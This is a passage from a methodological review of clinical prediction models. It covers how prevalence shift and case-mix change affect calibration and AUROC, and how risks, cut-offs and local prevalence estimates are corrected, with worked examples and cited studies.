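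Van Amsterdam defines a change in case-mix as a change in how common the cause is, while its effects stay the same. In diagnosis, the cause is usually the disease. Suppose a model that detects strokes on brain scans is moved from a general hospital, where the prevalence of stroke is 10%, to a stroke centre, where it is 40%. If the scan looks abnormal in 60% of patients with a stroke and 5% of the others at both places, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But an abnormal scan means a 57% chance of stroke at the general hospital and an 89% chance at the stroke centre. A model that gives every patient with an abnormal scan a risk of 57% is well calibrated for these patients at the general hospital, but its estimate is far too low at the stroke centre.

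In prognosis, the findings come before the outcome and often help to cause it. For example, a model that predicts heart attack or stroke within ten years from age and diabetes might be used first in a general practice and then in a diabetes clinic. If people with diabetes of the same age have the same risk in both places, the predictions will stay calibrated. But the AUROC will usually fall, because everyone at the clinic has diabetes and only age still separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

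| | Typical diagnosis | Typical prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Disease causes findings | Findings cause outcome |
| What differs between clinics | How common the disease is | How common the findings are |
| What should hold | Discrimination | Calibration |
| What should change | Calibration | Discrimination |

The diagnostic case is the pure prevalence shift described in the earlier sections. In the prognostic case, prevalence usually changes too, but only because the clinic sees patients with different findings.

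For the prognosis proof to hold, the model must also predict risk correctly for every kind of patient in the original data, and the new clinic must not see kinds of patients who were absent from those data. A model that overstates risk only in people over 80 may look well calibrated on average in a young population but poorly calibrated in a nursing home.

### Three simulated settings

Van Amsterdam simulated both cases in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic simulation, a single finding followed a bell curve with an average of 1 in ill patients and 0 in well ones, and only prevalence changed between settings. In the prognostic simulation, the spread of true risks changed, but the same findings always meant the same risk. The table shows what these settings imply for a model fitted in the screening programme.

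| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| True risk when the model predicts 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| **Prognosis** | | | |
| Prevalence | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| True risk when the model predicts 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The simulation illustrates the argument but can't show whether real patients behave this way, since the assumptions guarantee the result. Its prognostic half is still useful because it shows that the AUROC can differ between settings even when prevalence is the same and every predicted risk is right. The AUROC is lower in the hospital than in the general practice only because the hospital patients' risks lie closer together.

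### Why a narrower range of risk lowers AUROC

Suppose three clinics each have 200 patients, and a model gives every patient exactly the right risk. Prevalence is 30% at each clinic, so each has 60 patients who are ill and 140 who are well.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first 100 patients | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Risk of the other 100 patients | 50% | 40% | 30% |
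| Ill patients in each group | 10 and 50 | 20 and 40 | 30 and 30 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

At clinic A, there are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one ill and one well patient. The ill patient has the higher risk in 50 × 90 = 4,500 of them, and the two tie in 3,400. Counting each tie as half gives 6,200 / 8,400, or 0.74. At clinic B, more of the ill patients come from the lower-risk group and more of the well ones from the higher-risk group, so the same calculation gives 5,200 / 8,400, or 0.62. At clinic C, everyone has the same risk, so no model using the same information could do better than chance.

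Counting pairs in this way leads to a general formula for a model whose risks are all right:

AUROC = 0.5 + average gap / (4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

The average gap is the average difference in risk between two patients picked at random. At clinic A, the gap is 0.4 for half of these pairs and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.2. Dividing by 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 gives 0.24, and adding 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.74.

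The divisor is largest when prevalence is 50%, so a given gap produces a higher AUROC when the outcome is rare. In the prognostic simulation, the average gap was about 6 percentage points in the screening programme and 13 in the general practice, but the screening programme had the higher AUROC because its prevalence was 9%.

Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models in development*, simulated a model with two predictors at a fixed prevalence of 20%. Tripling the spread of one predictor raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80, although each predictor's effect on risk stayed the same. Raising the correlation between the predictors from −0.2 to 0.4 also raised the AUROC, from 0.64 to 0.68. Patients with a high value on one predictor then tended to have a high value on the other, which widened the range of risk. Two hospitals whose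 patients have the same average and spread of age and blood pressure could therefore get different AUROCs from the same model if the correlation between age and blood pressure differs.

### A test on published models

To test the argument on real data, van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models kept at Tufts Medical Center. The registry had the necessary figures for 1,170 validations (tests on new patients) of 342 models. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated the change in AUROC as a percentage of the difference between the original AUROC and 0.5, the value expected by chance. For example, a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 is a loss of 0.05 out of 0.25, or 20%.

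If the argument is right, these changes should vary less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. They did. The variance for diagnostic models was about 0.12 times that for prognostic models, and the standard deviations were about 14% and 39%, respectively. For a model with an original AUROC of 0.75, these correspond to typical changes of about 0.03 and 0.10.

However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and they had only 16 validations in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of prognostic to diagnostic variance is 3.4 to 15.1. Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because the test assumes that the changes are normally distributed and the validations are independent, and several validations of the same model are not independent.

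The two groups of models may also have differed in other ways. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a report on the same registry, found a median loss of 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the original patients and 17.2% when they were only distantly related. Models built with sound methods lost 0.9%, compared with 12% for the rest. If researchers built the 11 diagnostic models more carefully than the other group, or tested them on more similar patients, their AUROCs would have varied less regardless of the direction of cause and effect.

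Van Amsterdam could not test the other half of the argument, that calibration is steadier for prognostic models, because the registry data had no usable measure of calibration. The available evidence is discouraging. The Tufts researchers ran 158 of their own validations on clinical trial data, testing 108 models that predicted heart disease or the later course of a heart condition. The typical error in a predicted risk was half the average risk, or 5 percentage points where the average was 10%. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of a well-known coronary heart disease model that overestimates risk by amounts that vary substantially between settings.

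These failures don't refute the argument, because it implies stable calibration only when the model was right to begin with and nothing but the measured findings changes. Many models fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Doctors also treat the patients they consider most at risk, which lowers the risk the model was meant to predict, and they do so more in some hospitals and decades than in others. Still, a hospital can't assume a model's predicted risks are right just because the model is prognostic.

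### How much AUROC varies between validations

The most thorough estimate of how much AUROC varies between settings comes from the same registry. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,603 validations of 469 prognostic models. After allowing for chance, they found that a model's true AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.055 on average.

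Even a standard deviation of 0.05 between settings implies a 95% range of about 0.1 either side of a model's average AUROC. A model that averages 0.7 will therefore have an AUROC between 0.6, which is poor, and 0.8, which is good, in most new settings. Further validations can estimate the average more precisely, but they can't narrow this range, because it reflects real differences between settings.

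A single early validation can be misleading. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, describes the CRUSADE score, which predicts major bleeding in patients with heart disease. In its first validation, the score had an AUROC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After nine validations, the average was 0.69, and the expected range in a new setting was 0.50 to 0.89. Most of the 469 models have only one or two validations.

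These results fit the prediction that prognostic models won't keep a steady AUROC. Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared validations with one another, so an inflated AUROC in the original study could not add to the variation, whereas it might have affected the comparison of diagnostic and prognostic models. But they had no individual patient data, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from the range of risk and how much from models that were wrong in the new setting.

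### Telling a changed case-mix from a wrong model

Van Amsterdam advises against refitting a prognostic model just because its AUROC has fallen, since a narrower range of risk among the new patients would explain the fall. But the predictors could also have weaker effects in those patients. One way to check is to calculate the AUROC the model would have if all its predicted risks for the new patients were correct. Statisticians call this the model-based c-statistic (c-statistic is another name for the AUROC).

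The calculation uses the predicted risks instead of the actual outcomes. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of an ill patient and 0.7 of a well one, and the pairs are then counted as they were at clinics A and B. A difference between the original AUROC and this expected AUROC reflects the new case-mix. If the observed AUROC differs from the expected one by more than chance would produce, the model is wrong for these patients.

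Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, extended this method from the area under the ROC curve to the whole curve. They illustrated it with a one-predictor model that had an original AUROC of 0.740. Prevalence was 50% throughout.

| New population | Expected AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predictor has half the spread | 0.641 | 0.641 |
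| Predictor has half the effect | 0.740 | 0.641 |
| Half the spread and half the effect | 0.641 | 0.584 |

A hospital could not distinguish the second row from the third using the observed AUROC alone. In the second row, the model is correct, so refitting would not improve it. In the third, the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

The Tufts researchers applied the method to 28 of their validations, which tested models for patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original studies to 0.70 in the trial data. The narrower case-mix alone would be expected to lower it to 0.71, so it accounted for nearly all of the fall. One might expect this in clinical trials, which admit only patients who meet strict criteria. Models for chronic heart failure did worse, and both causes contributed. Across all 158 validations, the median AUROC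 fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and case-mix explained about half of the drop.

A model can pass this check and still be badly calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that the expected and observed curves almost coincide if the model gets every patient's odds wrong by the same factor. A pure prevalence shift produces exactly that error. They also compare the average predicted risk with the observed frequency, and they prove that a model that passes both checks is calibrated, apart from sampling error. The method needs predicted risks, so using it for NEWS requires first converting the points into probabilities.

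*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a variant that first rescales the predicted risks to fit the outcomes in the new data. The result reflects both the new case-mix and any overall weakening of the predictors.

The other approach is to reweight the new patients until they resemble the original ones. Suppose 20% of the original patients and 60% of the new ones had heart failure. Each new patient with heart failure gets a weight of 20 / 60, or 0.33, and each of the others gets a weight of 80 / 40, or 2. Patients with heart failure then account for 20% of the total weight, as in the original data. If the weighted AUROC returns to its original value, the case-mix explains the fall. When there are many characteristics to match, researchers fit a second model to estimate each patient's probability of belonging to the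 original dataset, then derive the weights from that probability.

*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) tried this on eight models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 12 datasets. Reweighting made the AUROCs more alike, so case-mix accounted for part of the variation. In simulations, the method gave the right answer only if the second model allowed for curved relationships and the new data included every kind of patient in the original population. For example, if all the new patients had heart failure, reweighting could not show how the model performs in patients without it.

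*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults within mental health and learning* reports that a model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in the older people for whom it was developed, 0.777 in working-age users of mental health services, and 0.696 in those with learning disabilities. The paper suggests that the last group may need a model with extra predictors. That may be right, but the AUROC could also be lower because working-age people differ less in their risk of falling, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

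An unchanged AUROC does not prove that a model still works. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* shows that a wider range of patients can hide weaker predictor effects, and that a test comparing only AUROCs then wrongly finds no difference between the populations.

### Where the argument stops

Many models use both causes and effects of a disease as predictors. A model for diagnosing heart attacks may use age, which raises the risk of a heart attack, and electrocardiogram changes, which a heart attack produces. If two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, the model's predicted risks stay calibrated but its AUROC changes. If the hospitals differ in a cause of heart attacks that the model omits, such as smoking, its predicted risks will be miscalibrated and its AUROC may also change.

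Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who need either discrimination or calibration to hold could, where possible, use only causes or only effects as predictors. Triage in an emergency department depends mostly on ranking patients correctly, which favours using effects, while decisions about long-term heart risk depend on the size of the risk, which favours using causes. The model then loses whatever the excluded predictors would have added.

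Sometimes a finding and an outcome share a cause, and neither causes the other. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Suppose 60% of smokers have yellow fingers and 10% have lung cancer, while 2% of non-smokers have yellow fingers and 1% have lung cancer.

| | 20% of patients smoke | 60% of patients smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of yellow fingers | 43% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 35% |
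| Risk of cancer with yellow fingers | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| Risk of cancer without them | 1.8% | 4.4% |

Both discrimination and calibration change, although smoking has the same effects in both clinics. The same probably applies in part to early warning scores, because a fast breathing rate and a later transfer to intensive care can both result from the same pneumonia. There is therefore no strong reason to expect discrimination or calibration to hold when the mix of illnesses changes.

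Differences in severity are also a problem, and van Amsterdam acknowledges that this spectrum effect makes the accuracy of diagnostic models vary in practice. The move to a stroke centre, one of van Amsterdam's examples, could violate the assumption in this way, because doctors refer patients there based on their symptoms, and severe strokes are likely to cause both clearer symptoms and clearer scans.

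Selecting patients by their test results can even produce the opposite of what the argument implies for diagnosis. Suppose a general practitioner gives 1,000 patients a test with three possible results.

| Test result | Patients | Ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The practitioner refers everyone with a medium or high result to hospital. Prevalence is 7.4% in the practice and 20% among the referred patients, but the risk is still 10% after a medium result and 40% after a high one. Calibration holds because referral depended only on the test result. The AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.71 because the 686 well patients with low results, who were the easiest to tell from the ill ones, are not referred. If the practitioner also refers some patients because they look unwell, and the model does not include that impression, the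 predicted risks will be wrong too.

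## How should predicted risks and cut-offs be corrected for a new prevalence?

A model trained on data where half the patients were ill will predict risks that are far too high in a clinic where one in twenty is ill. If only the prevalence differs, the clinic can correct every predicted risk by adding the same constant to its log-odds, without refitting the model. To calculate the constant, the clinic needs to know only the prevalence in the training data and its own prevalence.

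### The log-odds correction

The correction comes from the odds form of Bayes' rule. For a patient with a given set of findings:

odds of disease = likelihood ratio of the findings × odds of the prevalence

In a pure prevalence shift, the likelihood ratio is the same in the training data and in the new clinic. Dividing the equation for the clinic by the equation for the training data therefore cancels it:

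new odds / old odds = odds of the new prevalence / odds of the training prevalence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new prevalence − log-odds of the training prevalence

Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence predicts a risk of 30%, and the clinic's prevalence is 5%. The log-odds of 30% are ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85, those of 5% are −2.94, and those of 50% are 0. The corrected log-odds are −0.85 + (−2.94) − 0 = −3.79, which is a risk of 2.2%. The table lists corrected risks for other predictions.

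| Predicted risk (trained at 50%) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk at 5% prevalence | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

Every patient's log-odds fall by the same 2.94, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change.

The training prevalence in the formula must be the one that the model's probabilities reflect, which may differ from the one reported for the training data. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) warns that the nominal proportions in the training data need not match what the model has in effect learned. For example, if developers balanced the data and later recalibrated the model on ordinary patients, the formula should use the prevalence among those ordinary patients. One check is to average the model's predictions over patients from the same source as the training data. The average should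 equal the prevalence used in the formula.

### The risk behind a points total

The risk that corresponds to a given score changes with prevalence. Suppose a score of 6 means a 20% risk in a clinic with 10% prevalence. The odds of disease are 0.111 before the score and 0.25 after it, so a score of 6 has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. In a clinic with 2% prevalence, the odds before the score are 0.0204. Multiplying them by 2.25 gives odds of 0.0459, which is a risk of 4.4%.

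The Yale data for NEWS allow the same calculation. Of 1,000 admissions, 682 never reached a score of 5, and 7 of these patients deteriorated. Another 176 had a highest score of 5 or 6, and 8 of them deteriorated. The remaining 142 reached 7 or more, and 31 of them deteriorated. The last two columns assume a pure shift.

| Highest NEWS during the stay | Likelihood ratio | Risk at Yale (4.6% prevalence) | Risk at 1% | Risk at 10% |
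|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0.22 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 1.0 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 7 or more | 5.8 | 22% | 5.5% | 39% |

A highest score of 5 or 6 was about equally common in patients who deteriorated and in those who did not, so these patients' risk was simply the prevalence. A hospital that calls for an urgent response at 5 points is therefore acting on a risk of about 1% in the second-last column and about 10% in the last one. (These are highest scores over a whole stay, so they do not give the risk at the moment a patient first reaches 5.)

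A conventional cut-off thus fixes the number of points at which staff act, and lets the risk at which they act vary. A clinic that would rather act at the same risk everywhere has to move the cut-off. The total it needs is the one whose likelihood ratio equals:

odds of the chosen risk / odds of the prevalence

If a clinic acts at a 20% risk (odds of 0.25) and prevalence is 10% (odds of 0.111), its cut-off should be a total with a likelihood ratio of 0.25 / 0.111, or 2.25. At 2% prevalence (odds of 0.0204), the ratio must be 0.25 / 0.0204, or 12.25. A total with a ratio of 12.25 would mean a 58% risk at 10% prevalence. The higher cut-off misses more of the ill patients, and a simple score may have no total with a ratio that high.

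### Why balanced training data cause the same problem

Balancing the training data makes its prevalence different from that of every clinic that will use the model, including the one that supplied the data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe the same problem with case-control studies in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). A model trained on a case-control sample estimates probabilities that are not valid for the real population, because they depend on the prevalence the investigators chose.

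A prediction of 50% from a model trained on balanced data means that the patient's findings are equally common in ill and well patients, so the patient's actual risk equals the prevalence. Many programs flag patients at 50% by default, so in a clinic with 5% prevalence they flag everyone whose risk is above 5%. If the clinic wants to act at a 20% risk, it can correct the predictions and use a cut-off of 20%, or keep the original predictions and use a cut-off of 83%. Either method flags the same patients, but using both would correct for prevalence twice.

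The correction adjusts the predicted risks to the new prevalence, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* warns that many models for this condition, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, are developed on artificially balanced datasets, while fewer than 1% of people screened have it. It estimates that a model with 90% specificity would raise ten false alarms for each true case. Correcting the predicted risks would show doctors that a flagged patient has roughly a one in eleven chance of having the disease, but the number of false alarms would stay the same unless they also raised the cut-off.

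### Finding the new prevalence from a labelled sample

The most direct way to find the local prevalence is to establish the true diagnosis in a random sample of local patients, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 20 of 400 patients have the disease, the prevalence is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Across that interval, the corrected value of the 30% prediction, given earlier as 2.2%, ranges from 1.4% to 3.4%.

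A hospital with a labelled sample can estimate the correction directly instead of using the formula. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, add the same constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average corrected risk equals the share of the sample who had the outcome. For a well-calibrated model under a pure prevalence shift, this constant matches the one from the formula, apart from sampling error. The fitted constant also corrects other errors in the average risk, and the hospital does not need to know the training prevalence.

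### Finding it from unlabelled data

Diagnoses are often slow or expensive, while a model's predictions for local patients are available at once. Counting the flagged patients gives the wrong prevalence because some are false positives and some ill patients go unflagged. Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence predicts a risk of either 80% or 20% for each patient. It assigns the higher risk to 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. At a new clinic, it assigns the higher risk to 260 of 1,000 patients.

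The confusion-matrix method corrects this count with the model's known error rates. (A confusion matrix is another name for the two-by-two table.) It takes the formula for the share flagged from Bayes' rule and solves it for prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The estimated prevalence here is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The method assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate, measured earlier on labelled patients, are the same at the new clinic. With more than two diagnoses, the calculation requires inverting a matrix of error rates instead of solving one equation.

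The expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues uses the predicted risks themselves:

1. Take the training prevalence, 50%, as the starting guess.
2. Use the log-odds formula to correct every patient's risk to the guessed prevalence.
3. Average the corrected risks. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original predictions, until the guess stops changing.

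In the example, the first average is 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20%, or 36%. Correcting the original predictions to 36% gives risks of 69% and 12%, which average 27%. The next guesses are 22%, 18% and 16%, and after a few dozen rounds they settle at 10%, the method's estimate of the local prevalence. The corrected risks are then 31% and 2.7%, which average 10%, so another round changes nothing.

EM also assumes a pure shift, and it requires the original probabilities to be well calibrated. If the model has the same error rates but its probabilities are too extreme, at 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, EM estimates a prevalence of 20%, twice the true value. The confusion-matrix method still gives 10%, because it uses error rates measured in real patients instead of the predicted probabilities.

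Neither method can distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the scores. If a new scanner raises the false positive rate from 20% to 30% while prevalence stays at 10%, the model will give the high output to 35% of patients, and both methods will estimate a prevalence of 25%. Sometimes the problem is detectable. If only 12% of patients got the high output, the confusion-matrix formula would give an impossible prevalence of −13%, because 20% of patients should get the high output even in a clinic where no one is ill.

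Both methods also estimate the prevalence of the disease as the training data defined it. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tested such methods where the new hospital's labelling standard had no category for one of the tumour types. The methods did not detect the missing category, and the paper concludes that the correction has to come from the cohort's documentation. A hospital that defines sepsis more strictly than the model's developers did would face a similar problem, because the definition its doctors use cannot be worked out from predicted risks.

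### How accurate the estimates are in 2026

In recent tests, which method did better depended on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared them on standard collections of small images. The table shows the results for photographs in ten classes, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. The tests included 50 simulated extreme shifts, in which some classes almost disappeared. Each figure is the average squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratio of new to old prevalence.

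| Method | Uncalibrated model | After recalibration on labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted classes | 50.1 | – |
| Confusion matrix | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| EM | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 12.6 | 0.8 |

The recalibration here rescaled and shifted the outputs for each class separately. Simpler recalibration without the shift helped EM much less. Zhang and colleagues' own method starts with the images that the model classifies with high confidence, then adds the others one by one, updating the estimated prevalence each time. It had the lowest error after recalibration with the shift, but it relies on most predictions being confident and correct. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and lorries, but much less so for predicting which ward patients will get worse.

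A good estimate of prevalence did not always improve classification. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to correct the predictions, accuracy rose slightly under the most extreme shifts, but average sensitivity across the classes fell significantly. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that current ways of adapting a model are not consistently effective. The cut-off partly explains the fall in sensitivity, though. Lowering the probability of a rare class is the right correction, but a program that always picks the most probable class will then pick the rare one less often and miss more of its cases.

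Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Jev had no training data for their tasks, so there was no training prevalence to correct from, and they used its average prediction on a development set instead. Under simulated shifts, EM lowered the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no significant effect on three other datasets. The gain on hate speech is small compared with the error there, which was about 28 points even without a shift. Recalibrating on labelled data reduced the error far more than EM did on both financial news and hate speech.

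These tests used photographs and text, and the researchers resampled the data so that only the class proportions changed. The results support using EM when a hospital has a well-calibrated model and no local diagnoses. Even a modest number of labelled patients is useful, because their diagnoses can also show whether the model is calibrated.

### Tests on 30 medical imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues measured the effect of not correcting for prevalence. They collected 30 public image classification tasks, which used images such as X-rays, brain scans, photographs of the retina and images from inside the bowel. The tasks had between 1,200 and 121,583 images and two to eight classes. They trained the same type of neural network for each task, with balanced sampling, on half the images. They used 10% for recalibration and another 10% as a balanced test set. They drew "deployment" sets from the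 remaining 30%, in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. For a disease that is either present or absent, a ratio of 10 means a prevalence of 9% or 91%.

Calibration error grew as the deployment sets became less balanced. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method for neural networks, did not solve this. It divides all of a network's outputs by one number, which makes the predictions more or less confident but can't move them all towards one class. Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class, as the log-odds correction does. They fitted the constants on the recalibration images, weighting each image by the ratio of its class's deployment prevalence to its prevalence in those images. This kept the calibration error close to zero up to an imbalance ratio of 10, and it still worked when they deliberately made the deployment prevalences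 slightly wrong.

Choosing the more probable class after the correction also reduced the error rate by an average of 25% on the 24 two-class tasks, compared with no recalibration. Cut-offs tuned on the balanced test set did not carry over to the deployment sets.

Performance measured on the balanced test set was a poor guide to performance in deployment. At the ratio of 10, accuracy differed between the two by up to 0.18 without the correction and up to 0.41 with it. The larger gap probably arises because a network corrected for one prevalence makes more mistakes on a test set with another. Godau and colleagues recommend calculating the expected cost instead. In its simplest form, with all mistakes equally costly, this is:

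error rate = prevalence × share of ill patients missed + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Using the deployment prevalence in this formula, they could predict the error rate reliably from the balanced test set.

The deployment images came from the same datasets as the training images, so by design only the prevalence changed. The experiment therefore shows how much damage an uncorrected change in prevalence does, and that the correction repairs it when nothing else changes. It does not show how often prevalence is the only thing that changes between hospitals. Few researchers appear to make any correction. Of 53 papers published since 2020 that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

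### A test at hospitals left out of training

In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on real differences between hospitals, which is a harder problem. Their models predict whether the bacteria causing an infection will resist a given antibiotic, one to three days before the laboratory result arrives. The data are 7.5 million results from four US academic medical centres. A doctor elsewhere can enter the local rate of resistance in a web application, which applies the log-odds formula to the model's prediction.

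To test this, they trained models on three of the centres, recalibrated them on other patients from the same three, and applied them to the fourth. They repeated this with each centre as the one left out, which gave 20 combinations of model and centre.

| | Calibration error before | After | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 combinations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 15 |
| The 5 where prevalence differed by 3 points or more | 0.061 | 0.037 | 4 |

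As expected, the correction helped most where prevalence differed most. But more than half of the error in those five combinations remained, even though the researchers had used the exact prevalence at the fourth hospital. The remaining error must come from something other than overall prevalence, such as differences in how the findings relate to resistance. When the researchers resampled the data so that they changed only the prevalence, to 40% resistance, the correction reduced the median error much further, from 0.20 to 0.06. AUROC did not change in either test.

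A real hospital would not know its exact prevalence in advance, so it would have to estimate it from past results, which can become outdated as resistance changes. It would also have to decide which patients count as "local". Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* infections that ciprofloxacin could treat ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across units. They advise hospitals to fix the prevalence estimate before the evaluation begins and to keep monitoring calibration afterwards.

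### When the correction counts a difference twice

The correction makes predictions worse when the patients' findings already explain why prevalence is higher, as they often do in prognosis. Suppose a model correctly gives people with diabetes a 40% risk of heart disease and everyone else a 5% risk. In the training data, 20% of people had diabetes, so prevalence was 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. In a new clinic, 40% have diabetes, so prevalence is 19%. The model's predictions are still correct because they already account for diabetes.

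| | True risk | Model's prediction | "Corrected" to the true prevalence (19%) | "Corrected" by EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 40% | 40% | 53% | 83% |
| Without diabetes | 5% | 5% | 8% | 28% |
| Average | 19% | 19% | 26% | 50% |

The formula treats the whole rise in prevalence as the effect of factors outside the model, so it raises everyone's predicted risk on top of the increase that diabetes has already caused. EM does worse. It assumes that diabetes is as common among ill people, and among well people, as it was in the training data. Under that assumption, 40% of the new patients would have diabetes only if the prevalence of the illness were 50%, so EM converges to 50% with no indication that the estimate is wrong.

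A labelled sample prevents this mistake. The average prediction in the new clinic already equals the observed prevalence of 19%, so the constant that Li and colleagues fit would be zero. Before applying the formula, a hospital should compare its prevalence with the average uncorrected prediction for its own patients. If the two agree, there is no overall error to correct.

Many differences between hospitals combine both kinds of change. For example, patients may differ in age, which is in the model, and in other illnesses, which are not. A fitted constant then corrects the average predicted risk, but predictions can still be wrong for particular groups.

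### Too few local cases

A correction that fixes the average risk can still make decisions less safe. Li and colleagues tested models that predict death within two years in patients with lung cancer, using data from 123 patients, of whom 28 (23%) died. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 patients to fit the constant and another 31 to set cut-offs meant to misclassify at most 10% of patients overall. They then counted how many of the other 61 the system would release without a doctor's review.

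Before the correction, the model based on clinical data sent every patient for review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, but it released an average of 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall guarantee barely changed because these patients made up only 23% of the total, so the model could miss up to 44% of them and still be wrong about only 10% of all patients. The correction changed almost nothing for a second model, which was based on features of the scans.

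When the researchers set a separate cut-off for the patients who died, the share released fell to 1.7%, but 96% of all patients then went for review. A sample of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, and this method needs at least nine to release anyone at the chosen error rate. The researchers also had to use the same few deaths to fit the constant, set the cut-off and check the result. One small group of patients can't show how common this problem is, but the result is a good reason to count missed cases after a correction as well as check the average risk.

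### The case against automatic recalibration

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, argue that poorly calibrated models can mislead doctors and harm patients, and they recommend considering an update when predictions prove wrong. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, agree that poor calibration is dangerous. In their example, a model whose predictions are 20 times too low predicts a 2% risk of a heart attack for a patient whose risk is 40%. But they object to adjusting a model before anyone has asked why it is wrong.

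A model for cancer recurrence built at hospital A might be miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If B's practice is unusual, a version recalibrated to B will perform worse than the original in most other places. If B is about to adopt A's practice, the original will soon be the better model even at B. The outcome data alone would look the same in both cases.

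Swaminathan and colleagues criticise several studies of the Framingham score, which predicts coronary heart disease. Researchers found the score inaccurate in new populations, so they replaced its average risk-factor levels and its disease rate with local values. Replacing both avoids counting the risk factors twice, but most of the researchers did not investigate why the score was wrong for those populations.

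The causes they collect from other studies would call for different responses:

- A model overestimated delirium in intensive care, probably because hospitals differed in whom they admitted and how they sedated them.
- A model for heart disease and diabetes overestimated risk in a later population that used more statins and blood pressure drugs.
- A model for prostate cancer underestimated risk partly because doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and so found more cancers.
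- Two models for dementia still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the constant. The researchers had developed them in younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol have a different relationship with dementia.

In the prostate example, the recorded prevalence rose because doctors looked harder for cancer. Adding a constant to the log-odds might correct the predicted risks reasonably well if the extra cancers resembled the others. No single constant could have corrected the predicted risks in the dementia example.

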